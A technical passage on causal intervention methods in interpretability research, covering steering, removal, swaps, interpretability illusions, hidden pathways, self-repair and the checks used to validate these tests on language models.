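Steering tests whether changing the activation within the subspace is sufficient to change the behaviour. Removal tests whether the information in the subspace is necessary for the behaviour. Replacing the activation's component in the subspace with the one from another input tests whether the output follows the feature's value in that input. With any of these interventions, researchers can test specificity by checking that unrelated outputs stay the same.

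The results can differ for the same direction, as in the four-unit network:

| Part changed | Steering flips the first output | Removal disables the first output | A swap transfers the value of z | Second output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direction (1, 3, 0, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unit 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unit 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

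Unit 3 is the dormant direction. Pushing it far enough flips the first output, but removing or swapping it has no effect because it is 0 on every natural input. Removing a part that the network uses can also have no effect, if another copy can take its place.

A causal test also needs a prediction of how the output should change. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, describes a way to get this prediction from the model itself. Researchers first alter the input so that the feature takes a new value, and check whether the existing probe reads that value correctly. They then return to the original input and shift its activations along the probe's weights w until the probe gives the new reading. If g(h) = w · h + b is the current reading and c is the new value, the shifted vector is

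h + ((c − g(h)) / (w · w)) w.

If the model uses the feature in this form, its behaviour after the shift should resemble its behaviour on the altered input. This test is stricter than checking whether the output changes at all.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used swaps to compare directions found by prediction. It studied nine Pythia language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the base input is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source replaces "author" with "authors", which calls for "are". A swap's score is how much it raises the log-odds of the source's word over the base's.

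In the largest model, trained probes scored 3.42 on average, mean differences 2.91 and random directions 0.01. If the scores use natural logarithms, the first two correspond to multiplying the odds by about 31 and 18. The order was the same in all nine models, so directions found by prediction usually affected the output. Fisher's discriminant scored only 0.27 in the largest model, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions fitted with little or no regularisation steer poorly. The scores are averages over tasks and layers, using the best position in the text for each layer. They compare only the two expected words, so they don't measure specificity.

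### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing is an early and influential removal test, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied to the language model BERT. They used INLP to remove directions from BERT's final activations until a linear probe predicted a property little better than always guessing its most common value. They then used the altered activations to generate BERT's prediction of the word at each position. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94 per cent before any removal.

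Any large change to the activations can reduce accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the result of removing the same number of random directions. In the table, majority accuracy is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

| Property | Majority accuracy (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
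|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that removing information a probe can predict doesn't always reduce performance.

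Even this result depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. The researchers suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which a test at the final layer would not detect.

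INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to eliminate grammatical relations, leaving little to predict words from. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy should recover if the model had lost only the removed property. It reached only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had also removed other information. It returned to at least 92 per cent for the remaining properties.

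Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for three properties, using INLP and two methods that are more precise, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per value of the property, calculated from the average activations. The table gives word accuracy after targeted removal and then after the matching random removal.

| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | Fine part of speech (%) | Coarse part of speech (%) |
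|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. With the other methods, targeted removal always did more damage. Accuracy also recovered to about 97 per cent when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the correct labels. The original conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations still holds, but the drop in accuracy is 15 percentage points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, down from 87.

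The random control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. Directions that separate the values of a property may carry much more variance than random ones, so removing them may move the activations further. A closer control would move each activation vector the same distance as removing the subspace does, but in a random direction.

### Harding's ablate and modify interventions

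Harding describes an ideal version of these experiments, which real ones approximate to different degrees. An *ablate* intervention makes the activations less informative about one property and leaves everything else alone. We don't know how the later layers read the property, so Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins. If a(h) is the altered activation vector, every plausible probe g must become less certain:

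H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. For every other property, the predictions of the probes must stay approximately the same. The network uses the information if an ablate intervention makes its output worse in a way that fits the property.

For example, suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Ablating grammatical number should move both towards 50 per cent. If the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its output might be worse, but it would still favour the singular verb. The intervention would probably have disturbed its information about tense.

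A *modify* intervention moves the predictions of all the probes towards a chosen value, again without affecting other properties. When that value is the true one, Harding calls the intervention *correct* and uses it to test for misrepresentation. In the invented example of BERT rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room", we would change the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT rejected the sentence because it treated the word as a verb, the change should make BERT more likely to accept it.

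The requirement to affect every plausible probe matters when a layer contains copies of the same information. In the four-unit network, setting unit 2 to zero is not an ablate intervention for z, because a probe that reads unit 1 can still predict z with certainty. The output doesn't change, but this doesn't show that the layer's information about z is unused. Removing the direction (1, 3, 0, 0) satisfies the requirement and disables the first output.

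No experiment can check every probe or every other property. Harding suggests training several successful probes for each property and treating them as a sample. Researchers can then compare an intervention's side effects with those of random interventions of the same size. An experiment supports a claim about representation more strongly the closer it comes to the ideal test.

### Completeness and selectivity

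Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned similar requirements into scores. They trained validation probes separately from the probes that guide the intervention. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the intended one. If an intervention should change singular to plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the intervention should instead remove grammatical number, the target probability is 0.5 for each value, and the same prediction scores 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the predictions for another property change. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different quantity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention has to do well on both to score highly.

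In the experiments, BERT filled in the missing verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb, "keys", which should not affect the verb. The table shows four of the six methods at BERT's final layer, each at its most reliable setting.

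| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes activations to fool a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions linear probes read | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small subspace that linear probes rely on | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

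AlterRep uses the same kind of linear classifiers as INLP, but replaces the feature's value instead of removing it. It reduced BERT's accuracy on the original verb forms from 98.6 per cent to almost zero at most settings, as one would expect if BERT inflects the verb to match the changed grammatical number. Methods based on nonlinear probes were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three.

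The low scores for removal don't necessarily mean that the activations still encoded number. A validation probe learns from natural activations, where the subject is always singular or plural, so it may make confident but unfounded predictions once number has been removed. Canby and colleagues think this problem, which is inherent to removal, probably explains the low scores. A new probe trained on the altered activations would be a better test of what information remains. But the network's later layers, like the original probe, aren't retrained on those activations, so the original probe may be a better guide to how those layers respond.

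Completeness also depends on the validation probe reading the same copy as the network. In the four-unit network, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights might estimate z as 0.1h1 + 0.3h2. When z = +1, these two units are (1, 3) and the estimate is +1. Flipping the sign of unit 2 alone changes the estimate to −0.8, so the intervention looks complete, but the network's output stays the same. Flipping the sign of unit 1 alone changes the output, but the probe still gives +0.8. Completeness and selectivity therefore describe how an intervention affects what probes can read, and researchers still have to test the network's behaviour separately.

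Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used these measures to evaluate interventions on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Pythia-70M. Their method doesn't use a probe to guide the intervention, and it was more reliable than the earlier methods in both models. It changes the activations in the direction that most increases the score of a target word, such as "are", relative to the original word, "is". At the final layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output vectors. A small step in this direction must favour "are", whatever the model represents. The method is therefore useful for control, but it can't be used to test whether the network uses a subspace found by prediction.

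### When a few tests are enough

Intervening at every layer and training step would remove the main practical advantage of predictive measures. Lampinen and colleagues measured variance explained in many networks but ran their label-flipping test in only one. A few successful tests are weak support by themselves. If n randomly chosen cases all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is 26 per cent after ten successes and 95 per cent after one. To rely on a single test, we need a reason to expect the untested cases to be similar.

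For layers just before the output, the weighted-sum argument is such a reason. It requires only that the network's labels are correct, so it applies to perceptrons trained from other random starting points and to any training step after the network has learned the feature. It doesn't apply to the transformer encoders or vision-network pooling layers that Lampinen and colleagues also analysed, because nonlinear computation follows those layers. It also doesn't apply to an untrained network. A linear probe can already read the easy feature in such a network, but the output weights are random, so adding the difference vector could push the output either way.

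Even where the argument holds, it doesn't justify using variance explained to measure how much the network uses a feature. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the perceptron had learned it. The difference vector would pass the test at each of these steps, but the added variance could lie entirely in directions that don't affect the output, like unit 2 of the four-unit network.

Results from one layer may not hold at the next. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. Reading a single direction instead of the full activations narrowed the search to roughly the first half of the layers, but not to layer 5. The choice of predictive measure can help find the layers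 where interventions work. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa found that logit-lens scores were zero up to layer 15, rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, and tracked the effect of steering. Testing a few layers could show whether the scores also track steering in another model.

Directions and layers can also differ between models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compares directions for three kinds of error on medical questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 and peaked at layers 15 and 17. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the similarity was 0.34 and the peaks were at layers 5, 9 and 24.

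Generalising about function may be safer than generalising about location. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. Attention heads that focus on the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all of them, but their positions varied more. Trott measured attention patterns and did not test their causal role. Still, the results suggest that a claim such as "models of this kind develop a direction that controls verb number" may transfer to other models even when "the direction is in layer 12" does not.

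The location of an effect can change during training too. Arora and colleagues followed how a one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to use "any" after a negated subject. At step 1,000, swaps had an effect mainly at the first word, which carries the negation, and at the main verb, where the model predicts the next word. By step 2,000 the auxiliary verb had become important in the middle layers, and by step 3,000 the word "that" had too. A test at the end of training would not have revealed this sequence, so researchers who want to use a predictive measure throughout training should also intervene at some earlier steps, especially around when the behaviour appears.

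The conclusion an intervention supports also depends on the inputs tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that if an intervention changes how often a model refuses requests, this supports a claim about the prompts tested, not about new kinds of jailbreak. To extend the claim to other prompts, researchers need evidence or assumptions about what stays the same. For example, an effect found on sentences where two features always occur together gives little reason to expect the same effect on sentences where they don't.

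A successful test also covers only the subspaces that a predictive method has found. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention on a simple feature could override, and so hide, a subtler one that normally influences the output. In their follow-up, they say that the most easily found linear features do play an important causal role. The greater risk is missing other features, which may be hard to detect unless researchers already know what to look for.

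## When an intervention misleads

In the four-unit network, h = (z, 3z, 0, s) and the first output is the sign of h1 + h3. Swapping unit 2 alone has no effect on this output because the output does not depend on it, and swapping unit 3 alone has no effect because it is always 0. But a direction that combines the two units passes the swap test.

### How two ineffective parts can change an output

Take v = (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of units 2 and 3. Suppose the base input has z = +1, so its activations are (1, 3, 0, s), and the source has z = −1, which gives (−1, −3, 0, s′). Along v, the two differ by

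v · (h′ − h) = −6/√2.

The swap adds this multiple of v to the base, which lowers units 2 and 3 by 3 each and gives (1, 0, −3, s). Now h1 + h3 = −2, so the first output flips. The difference between the two inputs came from unit 2, and the swap moved part of it to unit 3, which affects the output.

The reverse swap flips the first output back, a swap between inputs with the same z changes nothing, and the second output never changes. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100 per cent. The direction v also passes the other tests. A probe along v reads z perfectly, and steering along v can flip the first output. Removing the projection onto v turns (1, 3, 0, s) into (1, 1.5, −1.5, s), which makes the first output wrong. On natural inputs, however, only unit 1 determines the first output.

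Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. The illusion requires a dormant component and an unread component that varies with the feature. They proved that an equal mix of the two gives the strongest result. The unread component must also vary enough for the swap to flip the output's sign. If unit 2 were 0.3z, the same swap would lower unit 3 by only 0.3, and the output would stay positive.

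### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the kind of two-name task described earlier. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model has to continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block of units that processes each token separately, lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

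The researchers used DAS, which learns a direction from the effects of swaps, to find one direction among the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped activations between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. If a direction controls name order, the model should then prefer the wrong name. The table shows the percentage fall in the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

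| Part swapped | Fall in log-odds (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

For the MLP, the nullspace contains every direction that the output weights map to zero, and it makes up at least three quarters of the dimensions. Changes there cannot affect the rest of the model, yet removing the nullspace part of the learned direction eliminated most of the effect. That part also separated the two name orders much better than the remainder did. This matches the pattern in v, except that the remainder here was only approximately dormant.

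By contrast, removing the nullspace part of the residual-stream direction made little difference. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later layer, so Makelov and colleagues defined the nullspace here as the directions that the three main name-copying heads cannot read. The residual-stream direction was also similar to the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names (cosine similarity 0.78).

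The researchers expect the illusion in many MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. If the residual stream carries a feature past such a layer, the layer's hidden units will usually vary with the feature too, and some combination of those units can write to the direction that later components read. This can happen even if the MLP has learned nothing about the feature. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect.

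Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in factual recall. Swapping only the component of an MLP activation along a learned direction could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the whole activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that editing a fact through a small change to an MLP's weights can work by the same mechanism. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer originally stored the fact.

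### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but see them as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. Their main technical argument concerns the nullspace test, which they apply to a three-unit network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into the hidden activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h2 + h3. Both groups accept that unit 3 genuinely carries the signal, but when Wu and colleagues removed its nullspace part, only 20 per cent of its effect remained.

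They got that figure by using the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. If we instead swap the full projection onto the line through that vector, the whole effect returns. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because the network has only one output, and removing the nullspace part of either direction leaves the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish a genuine direction from an illusory one in this small network, so the calculation does not show that the test fails in GPT-2.

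A harder problem is that we can describe the same activations in another way. In the four-unit network, v and (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2 both vary with z, and their effects on unit 3 cancel on every natural input. One could say the network contains two representations of z, and that swapping v reveals one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in their three-unit network, where rotating the hidden layer can exchange the two.

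They still consider cancellation a less likely explanation in GPT-2, because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating components took part in the task. They also treat attention heads and MLP layers as natural units of explanation, because researchers have found that these components do different kinds of work. These are arguments about plausibility, and someone who rejects those boundaries can still prefer the other description.

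Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. The MLP direction flipped 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that log-odds can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended log-odds in the original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

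The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and may not work for any other fact. This objection doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, where they tested with new names, objects and sentence templates.

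When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, they got nearly the same accuracies, 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The groups therefore disagree more about interpretation than about results. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

A direction can also mislead without a dormant component. In the four-unit network, the direction (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2 combines the unread copy of z with unit 4, which the second output reads. If the base and source have the same s but z changes from +1 to −1, a swap lowers unit 4 by 3 and makes the second output negative. This makes z appear to control that output, which depends only on s. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, report that DAS finds such combinations in language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit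 addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, so this differs from the earlier problem of unrestricted maps. For example, they describe a direction that would make a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is "is" or "are".

### Activations outside the natural range

Neither (1, 0, −3, s) nor (−1, 3, 0, s) ever occurs in the four-unit network unless someone intervenes. The second vector results from swapping unit 1, the unit that the first output actually uses. So an intervention can produce unnatural activations without being misleading.

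Common intervention methods often produce activations unlike those the network produces naturally. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding mean differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. With all three, the distribution of altered activations differed more from the natural distribution than the baseline did.

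Swapping units between natural activations makes it hard to avoid producing unnatural ones. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that the only convex shapes that swaps of individual units never leave are boxes with sides parallel to the units' axes.

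They call a departure from the natural range harmless if the later computation ignores it. If ψ is that computation, a change u is in its behavioural nullspace when

ψ(x + u) = ψ(x)

for every activation vector x under study. The mismatch between units 1 and 2 after a swap of unit 1 is harmless in this sense, because neither output reads unit 2.

A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after the intervention. It is also pernicious if it causes a dormant change, which has no effect in the contexts tested but alters behaviour in others. Whether it misleads depends on the claim being made. The swap along v supports the claim that v can control the first output, but not the claim that the network normally uses v.

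Adding a mean difference can activate a hidden pathway too. In one of their examples, four numbers feed three hidden units, and the network predicts class A whenever any hidden unit is active. The third hidden unit computes

h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third hidden unit is 0 for all four. The mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now predicts A, but only because the third unit has risen to 0.5. For the second B vector, the same addition works through the first hidden unit, which is also active for one of the natural A vectors. A success rate of 100 per cent would hide this difference.

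Grant and colleagues propose training interventions to stay close to natural activations. For each swap, they average natural activation vectors that have the feature values the altered vector should have. If this average is t and the altered vector is ĥ, they add a multiple of the following penalty to the usual DAS loss:

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t).

When multiplied by a small coefficient, the penalty reduced the departure from natural activations in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. In a small artificial task, one measure of this departure fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with a version of the penalty used without the DAS loss. The resulting directions also transferred better to inputs from a different part of the task.

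The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious departures, and Grant and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The four-unit network shows why. When z should change from +1 to −1, the target is (−1, −3, 0, s). Swapping along the mean-difference direction (1, 3, 0, 0) reaches the target exactly. Swapping unit 1 ends at a distance of 6 from it, and swapping v ends about 4.7 away. If we had to choose between unit 1 and v, the penalty would be lower for v, the misleading direction.

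### Planting hidden pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions rely on hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The two tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" for a person such as a king.

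Each planted unit computes max(0, u · x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore 0 on all those prompts and becomes active only if an intervention pushes x beyond that value. They planted 24 units at a time, with four kinds of effect:

- **Silent:** New units push directly towards an output word.
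- **Hijack:** The pathway drives one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** The pathway drives 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** The pathway drives 128 existing neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so that only their combination is unusual.

After each successful intervention, the researchers switched the planted units off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

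They first tested whether distance from natural activations could identify these cases. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance. A similar measure, distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations, did no better. Neither measure's average AUROC exceeded 0.62 for any combination of model, task and kind of pathway. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine interventions were.

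Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success may need a larger change. We can reproduce this in the four-unit network by setting unit 2 to 1.2z. Swapping v from z = −1 into z = +1 then gives (1, 0, −1.2, s), which flips the first output and lies 1.7 from the nearest natural vector. Swapping unit 1 instead also flips it, but at a distance of 2.

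Their own test looks at what happens after the intervention. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, they record its range on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range. If L is the log-odds after the intervention and L_c the log-odds with clamping, the score is

max(0, sign(L)(L − L_c)) / (median |L| on natural inputs).

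A score of 1 means that clamping reduces the margin between the two answers by an amount equal to the margin on a typical natural input. Changes that later layers don't use get a score of 0. A variant first projects each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations, which can also remove unusual combinations.

The table gives average AUROCs for wrong-mechanism successes on the pronoun task. The first two columns cover the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons outside their natural range.

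| Model | Distance, out-of-range pathways | Clamping, out-of-range pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projection and clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Out-of-range pathways score high partly because the test looks for exactly the kind of activity that the researchers planted. In-range pathways are harder to detect, and no method detected them reliably in every model. Projection helped more on subject–verb agreement, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.90.

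DAS was particularly likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with out-of-range pathways present, those pathways supplied most of the decision margin in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. On subject–verb agreement, this happened in at most 7 per cent of successes in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low figure to the model's strong natural signal for this task.

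In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successful interventions that relied mainly on out-of-range pathways from nearly 100 per cent to less than 5 per cent on the pronoun task. The success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. When the researchers applied the penalty but kept DAS away from the genuine subspace, fewer interventions succeeded, and at least 92 per cent of those that did still relied mainly on out-of-range pathways.

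### How often hidden pathways matter in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and measured the share of successful interventions that scored above 1. For ordinary interventions (swapping the whole activation vector, adding mean differences and using DAS), that share was at most 0.8 per cent in GPT-2 and Pythia and zero in Qwen.

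They then reran DAS with its original direction and one or more of the leading principal components excluded. In Pythia-6.9B, with one component excluded, the search still produced 2,232 successful interventions, none of which scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns scored above 1 with one component excluded. All of them came from interventions at the final token, which pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range and did not involve normally silent ones. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they cannot confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

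The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring only about pathways that the test can detect. On planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes in the out-of-range families but at most 2.6 per cent in the in-range families. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or another position. Results for individual configurations were also unstable. In one GPT-2 configuration, 246 of 1,024 successes used the wrong mechanism on one graphics processor, compared with 66 of 853 on another.

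### When a network uses a part but removing it does nothing

An intervention can also hide a real effect, as in the earlier variant of the four-unit network whose first output is the sign of h1 + h2. The table shows what happens to an input with z = +1.

| Change | h1 + h2 | First output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | + |
| Unit 1 set to 0 | 3 | + |
| Unit 1 swapped from an input with z = −1 | 2 | + |
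| Unit 2 set to 0 | 1 | + |
| Unit 2 swapped from an input with z = −1 | −2 | − |
| Both units set to 0 | 0 | Undecided |

Setting either unit to zero changes no decisions, although the output depends on both. Swapping unit 2 changes decisions, but swapping unit 1 does not. A researcher who counted only changed decisions would conclude that unit 1 has no role, even though its contribution is visible in the sum. Log-odds can therefore be more informative than accuracy when a network has several copies of a feature.

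In this example, the second copy does the same thing before and after the intervention. In a trained network, later components may also change what they do in response to an intervention, which is called self-repair. Suppose the output depends on unit 1 and a backup unit that copies z from unit 2, but only when unit 1 is close to 0. On natural inputs, unit 1 is always +1 or −1, so the backup is inactive. Swapping unit 1 from +1 to −1 leaves the backup inactive and flips the output. Setting unit 1 to zero activates the backup, which preserves the output. The backup is then a hidden pathway that masks unit 1's real effect.

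*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such compensation in language models recalling facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, a change in another layer's contribution made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and so might encourage backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, using one million tokens from the model's training data. It replaced each head's output with that head's output on a different input, then compared the change in the head's direct contribution to the next word's score with the change in that score after later layers had responded. The two changes would be equal if there were no self-repair, and the score would not fall at all if self-repair were complete.

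For each head, they averaged the results over the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the score fell by less than the head's direct contribution, but the repair was incomplete, leaving a small, noticeable drop. They used replacements from other inputs, not zeros, so the experiment also shows that swapping doesn't always avoid self-repair.

### Checks on a surprising result

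One check for a misleading success is to compare the effect of swapping the chosen direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping everything. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect on the output. In the original four-unit network, swapping the whole layer from z = −1 into z = +1 lowers h1 + h3 by 2. Swapping only v lowers it by 3, so swapping everything perpendicular to v must raise it by 1.

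Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation vector, and that this excess comes largely from the training objective. In the published results of the CausalGym benchmark, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of the whole-vector swap. The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the effect grows. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess just before the output disappeared in all fourteen models they tested.

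An excess does not prove that the mechanism is wrong. In GPT-2, the learned residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, but it passed the other checks. A wrong mechanism can also produce no excess. For example, if unit 2 were 2z, swapping v would lower h1 + h3 by exactly 2, the same as swapping the whole layer.

Researchers can also split the direction and test its parts. For v, swapping units 2 and 3 separately shows that neither works alone. In a language model, splitting a direction requires knowing which directions the later layers ignore, which is straightforward for an MLP's hidden units but not for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless recommend searching in the residual stream, because it carries any information that bypasses an MLP, and tracing which components write to and read from the direction. Even then, if the network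 has several copies of the feature, a part may seem to have no effect only because another copy compensates for the change.

When a removal has no effect, researchers can remove several suspected copies together. If the behaviour then fails, at least one of the copies was probably in use, but a larger removal also causes more general damage. To test for self-repair, researchers can hold later components at their values from before the intervention and measure the direct effect of the removed part. This stops the later components from compensating, but it also blocks any normal influence that passes through them and creates a combination of activations that the network may never produce.

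An intervention can cause dormant changes in a network's behavior, which appear only on some inputs. Grant and colleagues describe an intervention that produces class A in one context but class C in another, where the network would not produce class C without the intervention. Testing more contexts makes such a failure easier to find, but nobody can test every context.
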